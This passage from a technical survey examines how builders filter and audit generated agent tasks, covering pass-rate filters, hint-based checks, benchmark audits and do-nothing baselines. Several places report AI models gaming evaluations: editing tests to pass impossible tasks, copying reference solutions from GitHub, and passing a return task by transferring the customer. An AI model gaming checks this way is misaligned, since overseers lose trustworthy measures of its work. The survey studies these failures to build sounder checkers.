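Repeated attempts don't filter out every defective task. If the request says "refund it to my card" and Dana has two cards, a solver that picks one at random will match the golden calls about half the time. The filter would almost always keep this task, whether it made eight attempts or a hundred.

The value of *f* also depends on the solver. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) study programming benchmarks, where a model's accuracy is strongly correlated with how often tests wrongly accept its answers. A false-positive rate measured with one solver therefore may not apply to another.

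The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists as a critical condition for the pass@k estimator. Separate attempts by the same model are usually close to independent if the builder resets the database each time. But a ten-minute outage in a tool could make all eight attempts fail together. Attempts can also be nearly identical if the builder sets the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, close to zero. If all eight attempts are identical, they give no more information than one, and a task with a pass rate of 5% is kept 5% of the time instead of 34%. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because higher temperatures give more varied answers.

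Using several different models also adds variety, but less if they all fail on the same tasks. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* includes this correlation between models in its calculations, as well as the correlation between repeated verdicts from the same checker.

### Choosing the number of attempts

If ToolScale's tasks were like those in the pool, filtering them with eight attempts each would have removed most of the hard ones, but this can't be checked because the removal counts are missing.

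Gandhi and colleagues made 16 attempts per task with OpenAI's o3, a model now well behind the best. They discarded about half of their candidates and kept 3,255. They describe the discarded tasks as underspecified or invalid, but 16 failures don't prove this, because some of those tasks may have been too hard for o3. o3 solved roughly half of the tasks they kept in all 16 attempts.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a much more permissive filter for synthesized training tasks. An agent builds a database and tools, then writes a simple task with a solution function and a verification function. The solution function can use only the tools and ordinary logic, so it can't access the database directly. The agent revises the two functions until the solution passes, then makes the task harder step by step. One example, which is hard to solve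 but easy to check, asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated cities, hotels, restaurants or attractions, and with spending limits that depend on the price of the hotel.

This process produced "thousands" of tasks. DeepSeek then ran reinforcement learning on them, which trains a model by reinforcing its successful behaviour. DeepSeek kept only tasks with a nonzero pass@100, meaning that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. The report does not give the exact starting number, so the share of tasks removed is unknown.

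A hundred attempts make sense for tasks this hard. DeepSeek tested several models on a random sample of 50 synthesized tasks:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 12% | 18% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 47% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 51% | 65% | 74% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 62% | 75% | 82% |

A filter that gave DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp four attempts at each task would have removed about three-quarters of these tasks. The same filter with GPT-5 would have removed 18%. An average pass rate cannot go into the survival formula because pass rates differ between tasks. If every task had a pass rate of 12%, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would have solved 23% of them in two attempts and 40% in four. It solved fewer because it could solve some tasks fairly reliably but had pass rates close to zero on many others.

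When tasks are filtered during training, however, the solver changes as it learns, so its attempts do not share a single pass rate. Training also reinforces wrong attempts that the checker accepts, so *f* could rise over time, making broken tasks more likely to pass the filter.

Cost is another reason to limit attempts. Keren and colleagues report that one run of a customer-service task costs about $0.08 with Gemini-3-Flash and $0.49 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. At those prices, a hundred attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would cost about $7,700 with Gemini or $49,000 with Claude. Stopping at each task's first pass would cut the 100,000 attempts in the invented pool to about 10,000, most of them on the broken tasks. But the builder would lose the pass counts, which are an easy way to find suspicious tasks. For a company that is training a model anyway, the attempts may cost little extra.

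### Choosing the reference solver

A stronger solver can reduce the loss of hard tasks without giving broken ones as many chances to pass as extra attempts would. For 13% of the generated programming problems in *X-Coder* (2026), the best solution from DeepSeek's R1-0528 passed less than 20% of the tests. With GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, the share was only 3%. The paper treats such a low score from GPT-5 as a practical sign that the problem is flawed. Using R1 instead would have flagged about four times as many problems.

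Whether a model solves a task in several attempts also depends on the software around it. In *ProgAgent*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) generated four versions of each training task, with the same request and tools but increasingly large databases. When DeepSeek V4 Pro called the tools one at a time and had to read every result, its pass@8 fell from 0.95 on the smallest databases to 0.42 on the largest. When it wrote short programs that called the tools and printed only selected results, its pass@8 stayed above 0.90 at every size.

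A filter based on direct calls would therefore have rejected 58% of the tasks with the largest databases, even though the same model could solve most of them with programmatic calls. The comparison may somewhat favour programmatic calls, because the pipeline also used them to choose its final tasks.

Li, He and colleagues made eight attempts at each version of a task and kept the task only if its pass rate was above 0 and below 80% at all four sizes, which left 215 tasks. This rule is far stricter than a single round of eight attempts, since a task with a 5% chance of success on each attempt at every size would survive all four rounds only about 1% of the time.

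The main choices in these pipelines, all of which generate training tasks, are:

| Pipeline | Reference solver | Attempts | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues (ToolScale) | Not named | 8 | Presumably at least one |
| Gandhi and colleagues | o3 | 16 | At least one |
| Li, He and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 at each of four sizes | More than 0% and less than 80% at each size |
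| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | DeepSeek-V3.2, during training | 100 | At least one |

Builders can also keep tasks that the solver never passes. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses repeated runs to estimate difficulty and keeps valid tasks that expose a model's failures. It checks validity separately: the reference solution must pass, a solution that does nothing must fail, and a model checks that the instructions, solution, environment and checker are consistent. In the invented pool, this would keep all 100 hard tasks, but the validity checks would have to catch all 150 broken ones.

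Another option is to repair tasks. For coding tasks, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an agent that fixes errors found during inspection and adjusts parts of the checker that are too easy or too difficult. The task is then verified again.

### Using hints to separate hard tasks from impossible ones

If a solver fails a task repeatedly, a builder can give it part of the answer as a hint. The hint should make a hard task easier, but it shouldn't help if the task is unsolvable, for example because it involves an order that is missing from the database.

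Keren and colleagues use this idea to check generated benchmark tasks. They found that the complete golden calls were too strong a hint, because an agent could copy them without engaging with the request. Without a hint, a competent agent might fail a valid task because it was difficult. They therefore shuffle the golden calls and hide about 30% of each call's arguments, rounding up. The agent must work out the order of the calls and get the missing values from the simulated customer or the database. Gemini-3-Flash gets two attempts, and a task that fails goes back for repair or regeneration.

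In Dana's task, the hint might look like this:

```
refund_order(order=5117, card=???)
cancel_order(order=???)
```

Keren and colleagues tested the method on hand-written tasks from τ²-Bench, using a corrected version of the benchmark to decide which original tasks were invalid. They left out tasks that needed only minor fixes. The test set had 50 airline tasks, 8 of them invalid, and 86 retail tasks, 9 of them invalid.

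Of the tasks that the method accepted, 100% in airline and 97% in retail were valid. These figures make the method look slightly better than it is, because accepting every task would have given 84% and 90%. The retail results imply that the method accepted about two of the nine invalid tasks. Even with a generous hint, it also rejected about a quarter of the valid airline tasks and a sixth of the valid retail ones.

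Keren and colleagues also give direct evidence that an unsolved task can still be valid. In their finished benchmark, which they had made harder after the first check, 15 tasks were not solved by any combination of agent and simulated customer they tried. They examined all 15 by hand, judged them valid and attributed the failures to the agents' mistakes. A filter that kept only the tasks those agents solved unaided would have removed all 15.

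*CLI-Universe* (2026) instead uses hints to try to remove tasks that are too easy. Its pipeline generates command-line tasks for training, each with an internal hint that gives the key steps of a solution and the intermediate results to expect. One agent attempts the task with the hint, and another attempts it without. The pipeline keeps the task only if the first agent succeeds and the second fails. The tests must also fail in the initial environment and pass after the successful attempt. The full pipeline keeps 33.6% of the candidate tasks.

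A single unaided attempt is a rough measure of difficulty. If the attempt with the hint always succeeds, filtering on it would remove half of the tasks with an unaided pass rate of 50% and keep 95% of those with a pass rate of 5%.

### What a success with a hint does not prove

A hint can supply information that the request should have contained. Suppose Dana asks for a refund to "my card" without saying which one. With the hint above, the agent must still choose a card. But the mask might hide the order number instead:

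```
refund_order(order=???, card=Visa)
```

With the hint, the agent can refund the Visa and pass. Without it, an agent would have to guess, because the request doesn't specify the Visa. A success with a hint shows that the tools can produce the accepted outcome and that a solver can reach it with help, but not that the request alone contains enough information.

This matters more for the rule in *CLI-Universe*, because a request with a missing detail fits the rule's pattern exactly. The agent without the hint fails, and the agent with the hint succeeds because the hint provides the missing detail. If all 150 broken tasks in the invented pool had this defect, the rule would keep 147 of them, along with 95 hard tasks and 375 ordinary ones, raising the broken share from 15% to 24%. If the broken tasks were impossible and the hint made no difference, the rule would keep only about three of them.

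The pipeline in *CLI-Universe* first checks whether each task's specification is clear, which should remove many incomplete requests. Human judges accepted 72% of the specifications before this check and 91% after it.

Builders can check for missing details by comparing the hint with the request. The agent should be able to find each value in the hint, such as "Visa", in the request, in the simulated customer's instructions or through a tool. If it can't, success with the hint is not evidence that an agent could solve the task without it.

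## What a pass rate says about whether a task is correct

After replaying the golden calls and making eight attempts at a task, a builder knows how many of those attempts the checker accepted. To test whether no passes means a task is broken and several passes mean it is sound, researchers have to identify the broken tasks without looking at their pass rates, then compare the two. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for a set of programming tasks in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*. Their tasks are for training, not for a benchmark, and come from real software projects on GitHub instead of from a language model.

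### Tasks taken from GitHub

The tasks belong to SWE-Gym, which Pan, Wang and colleagues built from 11 Python projects and describe in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024). Each task is based on an issue (a user's report of a problem) and the change a developer later made to fix it. The agent gets the issue and the old code, and writes its own fix, or patch. The patch passes if the hidden tests that failed on the old code now succeed and the others still succeed.

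The issue corresponds to the request in Dana's task, the old code to the initial state, the developer's patch to the golden calls, and the hidden tests to the checker. Pan and colleagues kept a task if the developer's patch passed more tests than the old code did, which left 2,438 tasks. Like the replays of generated tasks, this replay runs only one correct solution, so both kinds of task can have checkers that reject other correct solutions.

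The error rates may be very different, however. A developer who already knows the fix usually writes tests to stop the bug from returning, and the issue often leaves out requirements that those tests check. The writer of a generated task can see the golden calls while writing the request, so they can make the two match.

### Checking the tests with alternative fixes

Zhang and colleagues began with 2,265 usable tasks. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compared the issue with each check in the tests that a patch must newly pass. Neither model saw pass rates. If either suspected that a check could reject a correct patch, each wrote an alternative patch that followed the issue but differed from the developer's in the suspect detail, then ran the tests on it. The suspicion counted only if the tests rejected an alternative that its author considered a reasonable reading of the issue.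 On 374 tasks, mostly ones where the models disagreed or were unsure, they also reviewed each other's patches and debated, which cleared 171 of those tasks.

Running the tests proves that they reject the alternative, but only a model has judged whether the alternative is correct. Two of the researchers therefore reviewed a sample of checks without knowing the models' judgments. For 33 of 45 suspect checks, both agreed that what the check required could not be determined from the issue or the code. Among 30 checks from tasks that the models had cleared, one researcher found three such cases and the other found one.

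The models judged the checks of 2,001 tasks, and 1,091 of those tasks (55%) had a test that rejected a correct patch. About half of these cases involved behaviour that the issue did not ask for. About a fifth involved exact strings, about a fifth involved arbitrary design choices, and about a fifth involved functions or other interfaces that the issue did not name.

Some of these faults are easy to fix. One issue reported that removing a nonexistent permission raised no error, but the test also required a specific error message that the issue did not give. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, failed all eight attempts at the task, then passed seven of eight after the researchers added one sentence with the message. They tried to repair 588 tasks by adding the missing requirement, and 184 of the repairs passed their checks. They removed the tasks whose repairs failed, along with those that no change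 to the issue could fix.

### Most of the unsolved tasks were flawed

Qwen3.5-9B was also the reference solver and attempted each task eight times. Zhang and colleagues then sampled 512 original tasks, leaving out those the solver always passed. In the table, a task counts as flawed if its tests reject a correct patch and the researchers removed the task instead of repairing it. The last column shows how many groups of training attempts on flawed tasks affected the model, as explained below.

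| Passes in eight attempts | Tasks | Flawed tasks | Groups with an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 57 (74%) | 21 |
| One to seven | 435 | 85 (20%) | 461 |

If repaired tasks also count as flawed, the shares are 83% and 28%. Counting only the verdicts that both models upheld gives 68% and 13%. A separate group of human annotators had earlier labelled many of the same tasks, and their labels give 61% and 21%. By all these measures, tasks with no passes were much more likely to be flawed.

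Further attempts strengthened the evidence. In the larger pool from which the sample came, the researchers gave the solver 16 more attempts at the unsolved tasks, with a larger budget. Of the tasks that remained unsolved, 79% were flawed, compared with 34% of those the solver now passed at least once.

A pass rate of zero does not prove that a task is broken. The audited collection, SWE-Gym-Verified, has 1,087 tasks, including 138 that the solver never passed. During training on a selection from this collection, 7.6% of attempts at these never-passed tasks earned a reward, compared with 0.8% for the unsolved flawed tasks in the original sample. So some of the tasks that a filter for zero pass rates would have deleted were valid, and the model could learn to solve them.

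### A test that demands an unstated warning

The 85 flawed tasks with at least one pass are more troublesome, because a filter that deletes unsolved tasks would keep them all. One comes from pandas, a data analysis library whose `read_json` function accepted either a file or a JSON string. The issue asked the developers to deprecate string input, which means warning users that it will stop working, but did not suggest any wording for the warning.

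The hidden test requires the sentence the pandas developers eventually wrote, which begins "Passing literal json to 'read_json' is deprecated". A patch that words the same warning differently fails.

In one group of eight training attempts at a task, every patch added a warning. Two reproduced the official sentence and passed, while four others failed only the test of the wording. The passes therefore mostly measure whether the model can guess or remember that sentence, even though the solver's pass rate before training, two in eight, makes this look like a fairly hard but valid task.

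A generated database task can have the same fault. Suppose `cancel_order` also takes a free-text reason, and the golden call gives "customer request". If the checker compares whole databases, an agent that writes "customer asked to cancel" fails, even though it did what Dana wanted. Some attempts will happen to use the expected words, so the task will probably survive a filter that requires one pass in eight attempts.

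### What deleting the unsolved tasks removes

In the sample of 512, such a filter would delete 57 of the 142 flawed tasks, or 40%. It would also delete 20 tasks that do not count as flawed, including seven that the researchers could repair.

The flawed tasks that remain after filtering affect training more than their number suggests. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO, in which, as in Orchestrator's training, a group of attempts at a task has no effect if all of them earn the same reward. Attempts at an unsolved task almost always do. Across three training runs, 482 groups on flawed tasks had differing rewards, and only 21 of them, about 4%, came from unsolved tasks. The filter would therefore leave about 96% of the groups through which flawed tasks affected training.

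In the pandas task, that signal favours copying the official sentence. To see how often such checks decided the outcome in other tasks, the researchers switched off the suspect checks in 20 sometimes-solved tasks where this was possible. About 30% of the failed attempts then passed.

The 40% and 4% figures depend on the mix of tasks. Unsolved tasks made up 54% of the pool of 1,413 tasks, but Zhang and colleagues limited them to 15% of their sample. At the flaw rates measured in the pool, deleting all its unsolved tasks would remove about 82% of the flawed tasks and lower the flawed share from about 47% to 18%. If the pool's tasks behaved like those in the sample, this would also remove about a quarter of the training signal from flawed tasks. The filter would delete about 220 tasks that do not count as flawed.

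### Training on filtered and audited tasks

The researchers tested the practical effect by training Qwen3.5-9B on three sets of 512 tasks. The first was the original sample. They made the second, the filtered set, by replacing the original's 77 unsolved tasks with tasks that the solver sometimes passed. The third, the audited set, came from SWE-Gym-Verified and matched the original sample in difficulty.

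They then measured how many tasks the trained models solved on two benchmarks of real programming problems, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations:

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | |
| Original | 60.2% ± 2.1 | 53.5% ± 2.1 | +1.4 ± 0.9 |
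| Filtered | 61.3% ± 2.1 | 51.4% ± 3.0 | +0.9 ± 2.5 |
| Audited | 62.6% ± 1.1 | 56.2% ± 1.3 | +3.9 ± 1.2 |

The evidence for auditing is stronger than the evidence against filtering. Averaged over the two benchmarks, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original tasks. The filtered runs varied so much that leaving out the worst one would raise their average gain to 2.3 points, above the average for runs on the original tasks. The filter may help a little, but these runs don't show that it does.

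The audited set may have produced better results because it had fewer misleading rewards, or because its unsolved tasks were ones the model could learn from. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also covers only one 9-billion-parameter model, one source of tasks and one training method. Language models gave the verdicts, and the researchers checked only 105 items by hand.

Ranking the three task sets by training reward would have given the wrong order. The model earned the most reward on the filtered set (60.6%, against 57.8% on the audited tasks and 52.1% on the original ones), partly because its tasks were easier, but training on that set produced the smallest gain on the benchmarks.

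### Wrong patches that pass

A pass is also weak evidence that the checker is correct, because the attempt it passed may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 distinct patches that passed the tests on the audited tasks. They counted a patch as a false positive only if both models judged it incorrect and a short program exposed the error. The program had to give the same result on the old code and the developer's version but a different result on the patch, which means the patch had broken something that used to work.

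By this rule, 26.1% of the passing patches were false positives. The researchers reached no firm verdict on another 37.3%. The rule misses patches that fix only part of the problem, but it may also count some correct patches as false positives. Two people checked 15 of the false positives, and one judged only 10 of them to be wrong, the other 12.

These errors were common no matter how often the solver passed a task. For every pass count from one to eight, 19% to 36% of the passing patches were false positives. A high pass rate is therefore weak evidence that a checker can detect wrong work.

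The effect of false positives on training is less clear. Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught about a quarter of them, and the average benchmark gain rose from 3.9 to 4.5 points, well within the variation between runs. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. Of 17,861 tasks that had passed the usual check against a reference patch, 30% still gave full reward to a plausible wrong patch. A model trained on 4,889 of these tasks with strengthened tests reached 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 training steps, compared with a best score of 55.5% in 350 steps with the original tests. Every task in that experiment had started with inadequate tests, whereas Zhang and colleagues had added tests to only 143 of 512 tasks. But most of the comparisons in *Arctic-SWE* rest on single runs.

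A model can also pass a task without solving the problem. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that models sometimes pass tasks that cannot be solved as stated, for example by editing the tests.

### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

Benchmarks made from GitHub issues have the same problems, even after people have screened the tasks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks that software engineers selected in 2024 to exclude unclear issues and unfair tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that the model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts.

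They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One test, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description did not mention. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 had trouble with them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. That share is 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the other 362 tasks may include more. Not all of the chosen tasks had zero passes, and o3 may have solved some of them in many of its 64 attempts.

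GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. A model can therefore pass through memorization even when the request lacks necessary information. This is less likely with a newly generated task, at least until its builder publishes it.

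OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter read the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as potentially broken. Agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment on each. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

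By then, the best models had passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, at least a tenth of the benchmark must have been both broken and solved. Weak tests explain some of this, since they let incomplete work pass, and copying explains some as well. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one model copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved, and that only 237 of those results held up after they blocked access to the site.

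Dan and colleagues then repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. More than half of the repairs changed only the grading setup. Another 119 dealt with tests that required something the instructions did not state. To check a rewritten instruction, they had an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution write code from it. That code had to pass the hidden tests. The best agent solved all but four of the 642 remaining tasks (99.4%).

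### How much a zero proves

Other evidence suggests that a pass rate of zero means different things in different collections. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that low-quality tasks were much more common among those a model never solved than among those it usually solved. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states that a task a frontier model fails in every one of 100 attempts is most often broken. The guide bases this on practical experience and gives no counts.

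*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) gives counts that point the other way. It examines 125 command-line tasks that no agent had passed honestly:

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Still a candidate for a hard but valid task | 78 |
| No adequate evidence that the task can be solved | 21 |
| Faulty reference solution or checker | 14 |
| Technical failures prevented a fair test | 8 |
| Passable only by exploiting a weakness | 4 |

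The technical failures are a reason to read the logs before attributing a failure to the task or the solver. On one task, all 18 ordinary attempts ended in a system failure before the agent had done any substantial work.

Such differences are expected, because the chance that an unsolved task is broken depends on how many broken tasks the pool contains. In the invented pool of 1,000 tasks, 150 were broken, and they made up about 65% of the tasks with no passes in eight attempts. If earlier checks had removed all but 15 of the broken tasks, that share would fall to about 16%, and nearly all the other unsolved tasks would be hard but valid. A filter that deletes every unsolved task is therefore most useful on an unchecked pool. It does the most harm on a pool that a builder has already cleaned, because most of the tasks it deletes there are valid.

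Reading failed attempts can help avoid deleting hard tasks along with broken ones. Dobrovolskii, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Longtail-SWE*, did this for a benchmark of GitHub tasks in 13 less common programming languages, where usable tasks are scarce. One model attempts each task. Another compares the attempt with the issue, the tests and the developer's patch, and decides whether the agent or the task was at fault. If the task was at fault, a third model revises the tests or adds a clarification to the issue. The selected tasks needed an average of 4.2 rounds of this process, and three different models had to accept each one. After a final review that drew on 5,688 attempts, the researchers still excluded 35 of the 237 tasks that had passed.

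## Finding tasks that can be passed without acting

Replays and repeated attempts test for broken or impossible tasks. A task can also be defective because it is too easy to pass, and the last of ToolScale's rules removes any task that an agent can solve without actions. Testing for this takes almost no compute, because a do-nothing agent doesn't need a language model. The result is harder to interpret than an error in a replay, because a task might need no actions for several reasons, some of them legitimate.

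### Four kinds of task that need no actions

Small changes to Dana's task produce each kind:

- The request is already satisfied. The database lists order 5117 as cancelled and refunded before Dana asks.
- The task only reads data. Dana asks when the lamp will arrive.
- The rules forbid the request. The order has shipped, so the agent should explain that it can't cancel it.
- The model already has the answer. Dana mentions the price and then asks for it, or she asks something the model learned in training, such as which currency Japan uses.

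A request that is already satisfied is usually a generator's mistake, though a builder might want to test whether an agent notices that an order is already cancelled. A task meant to test tool use is defective if its prompt contains the answer. But answering questions and refusing forbidden requests are a normal part of customer service.

A builder can look for these tasks with a do-nothing agent, with a no-tool screen, or by checking whether the list of golden calls is empty. The do-nothing agent here makes no tool calls and sends no messages. The table gives the results for a checker that compares databases and looks for any required text. In the first three rows, the task requires no text.

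| Kind of task | Do-nothing agent | No-tool screen | Golden calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already satisfied | Passes | Passes | Include changes |
| Only reads data | Passes | Passes | Lookups only, or empty |
| Rules forbid the request | Passes | Passes | Lookups only, or empty |
| Answer in the prompt or in memory | Fails, because it sends no answer | Passes | Usually a lookup |

No single test separates all four. The golden calls help most when a builder reads them alongside the do-nothing result. If the golden calls include `cancel_order(5117)` and a do-nothing agent still passes, the call changed nothing. Either the order was already cancelled or the call failed silently, as it would if the order were missing. The builder should investigate both possibilities.

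If the golden calls contain only lookups, someone still has to read the request and the rules to tell whether the task is valid. The agent may be right to refuse the request, or the generator may have left out a required change, such as a cancellation, and the golden calls look the same in both cases. An empty list of golden calls is even less informative, because some builders record lookups as golden calls and others record only changes.

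Some filters accidentally remove tasks that the agent should refuse. For example, Prime Intellect requires the checker to reject the initial database, which would exclude every valid refusal task if the checker looked only at the database.

### A do-nothing agent on τ-bench

The best-known measurement is in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025), which presents a checklist for benchmark builders and applies it to ten existing benchmarks. On τ-bench, an agent that returned immediately without acting passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks (7 of 115). A GPT-4o agent had scored 35% on the airline tasks.

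The result follows from τ-bench's scoring, which checks only the final database and any required text. In one task, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent is supposed to look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable. The correct outcome leaves the database unchanged and the task requires no text, so an agent that does nothing passes.

Repeating each task doesn't lower the score of an agent that does nothing. τ-bench measures consistency with pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts at a task pass. An ordinary agent's pass^k usually falls as *k* grows, but a do-nothing agent behaves the same way every time, so it scores 38% for any *k*.

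Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that replied with the entire contents of the database. It scored 40% on airline and 9.6% on retail, passing about one more airline task and four more retail tasks than the do-nothing agent. The extra tasks required text that a reply could easily include by accident, such as "4".

Other checkers have the same weakness. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites, the correct answer to some questions is "N/A". The language model that judges the replies accepted an empty reply as correct, so an agent that did nothing could pass 4.4% of the tasks.

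### Scoring in later versions

Later releases of the benchmark changed some of the scoring, but they did not remove this mechanism. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), which tests agents on τ²-Bench, documents the rules in two releases:

| Domain | October 2025 release | March 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | Database and required text | Unchanged |
| Retail (114 tasks) | Database and required text | Database, plus statements about the attempt that a language model judges |
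| Telecom (114 tasks) | Tests of the final environment; 20 tasks also require certain actions | Unchanged |

A do-nothing agent therefore still passes any airline task that expects no database change and requires no text. In retail, 112 of the 114 tasks now use judged statements, but the list of statements is empty for 72 of them. The final database alone decides those 72 tasks and the two that don't use statements. A do-nothing agent would pass any of these 74 tasks that expect no change.

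The 38% figure may not apply to the newer releases, because some of the tasks have changed too. Sierra, the company behind *τ²-Bench*, corrected expected actions and tightened evaluation criteria when it released τ³-Bench, the next version. Such corrections can raise or lower a do-nothing agent's score. For example, a do-nothing agent failed the original $150 certificate task but passes the database comparison in the corrected version. A builder should therefore measure the do-nothing score again after each release.

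### A transfer that passed as a return

An agent can also pass a task without doing what was asked, even though it takes other steps. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at Task 10 in the retail part of τ²-Bench, in which the customer asked to return two orders. The agent, which used the model Kimi-K2.6, transferred the customer to a human and never called the return tool. The checker passed the attempt, but expert reviewers who read the full record judged it a failure.

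The database was unchanged at the end, which matched the checker's target state, and none of the scoring criteria required a return. The agent had spoken to the customer, but an agent that did nothing would have gotten the same result from the database comparison.

Vaghasiya and colleagues do not explain why the expected database contained no returns, and the fix depends on the reason. If the rules allowed the returns, the golden calls are wrong and the builder should add them. If the rules forbade the returns, the expected database is correct, but the checker also needs to test whether the agent handled the refusal properly.

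### Checking more than the final database

A builder can often repair these tasks by adding a requirement to the checker. The simplest is that the agent's reply must contain a particular fact, which is also one of ToolScale's criteria for success. Suppose Dana's order has shipped and she asks, "If you can't cancel it, when will it arrive?" The checker can require the reply to include the delivery date, which the agent can find only in the database. An agent that does nothing then fails, as does one that refuses without looking up the order.

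The fact a checker looks for must be hard to guess and must not appear in the request. A single digit is a poor choice, as the agent that printed the whole database showed. Simple text matching also ignores negation, so a checker that looks for "shipped" would accept "Your order hasn't shipped yet". The checklist by Zhu and colleagues covers both problems, as well as replies that list every possible answer.

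The checker can also use the log of tool calls to confirm that the agent read the records it needed. For the refusal, it would check that the agent saw the status of order 5117. It should not require a call to `get_order`, because `get_customer` might return the same information. ToolScale requires an attempt to operate on the same database entries as the golden calls. That rule could confirm the agent read the right records, but only if reading counts as operating and the golden calls include the lookup.

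Reading a record doesn't show that the agent understood it. An agent could look up the shipped order, overlook its status, and refuse because it wrongly believes that lamps are non-refundable. Requiring both a fact and a lookup makes an accidental pass less likely, but a language model or a person may still have to judge the agent's explanation.

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose reporting tool use, task completion and the final outcome separately instead of as a single verdict. In Task 10, this would have exposed the missing return if the tool-use criterion required it.

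If a builder can't repair every task, publishing the do-nothing score at least gives readers a baseline. The checklist includes reporting results for trivial agents, but of the ten benchmarks Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, did so. It reported results for a search engine.

Scoring the two groups of tasks separately is even more useful. Suppose two agents each pass 25 of the 50 airline tasks, or 50%. The first passes all 19 tasks that a do-nothing agent passes, but only 6 of the other 31. The second passes 5 of the 19 and 20 of the 31. The overall score doesn't show that the first agent rarely completes a job that requires a change, or that the second often makes changes it shouldn't.

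### What deleting these tasks would lose

Deleting every task that a do-nothing agent passes would bring that agent's score to zero, but it would also remove most tests of whether an agent refrains from actions the rules forbid.

The τ-bench results show that those tests do measure something, since an ordinary agent doesn't automatically get the 38% that Zhu and colleagues describe as an overestimate of performance. On the 19 airline tasks, the checker required no text, so apart from technical failures, an agent could fail only by changing the database. If the GPT-4o agent had left the database alone on all 19, it would have scored at least 38%. It scored 35%, so it must have made unwanted changes in some attempts or had technical failures. In a real airline, an unwanted change could be an expensive refund or a cancelled flight.

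If no task calls for a refusal, a benchmark can't distinguish an agent that checks the rules from one that does whatever the customer asks. Suppose every order in the simulated shop is pending. An agent that cancels any order on request gets full marks, even though it would also cancel shipped ones. If training data has the same gap, the model never gets a reward for refusing and may learn to act on every request.

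Keeping the tasks without repairing them causes the opposite problem. A model in training could earn a reward on 38% of such tasks by doing nothing, and it might learn to do so if the other tasks were hard. A builder therefore needs both tasks where refusing is correct and tasks that require action, scored so that neither always refusing nor always acting is favoured.

### Pairing a refusal with a task that requires action

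Each task that the agent should refuse can be paired with an almost identical one in which it should act. For example, Dana asks the agent to cancel order 5117 in both versions, but the database lists the order as shipped in the first and pending in the second. The agent passes the pair only if it handles both versions correctly.

Assume that the agents below make the cancellation correctly whenever they attempt it:

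| Agent | Pending order | Shipped order | Average | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cancels | Passes | Fails | 50% | 0% |
| Does nothing | Fails | Passes | 50% | 0% |
| Cancels at random, half the time | Passes half the time | Passes half the time | 50% | 25% |
| Checks the status | Passes | Passes | 100% | 100% |

An agent that ignores the status and cancels with probability *q* passes both versions with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25%. Requiring an agent to pass both versions therefore removes most of the benefit of ignoring the status.

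The two requests should have the same wording. If only the request that should be refused mentioned a delivery van, a model could learn to refuse any request that mentions one. The tool must also permit the forbidden action, so that the pair tests the agent's restraint. If `cancel_order` rejects shipped orders, an agent that always tries to cancel passes both versions, because its attempt on the shipped order leaves the database unchanged.

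The version that requires action also helps validate the refusal. A successful replay on the pending order shows that the order exists and that the cancellation tool works. A refusal alone doesn't show this, because a broken tool would also leave the database unchanged.

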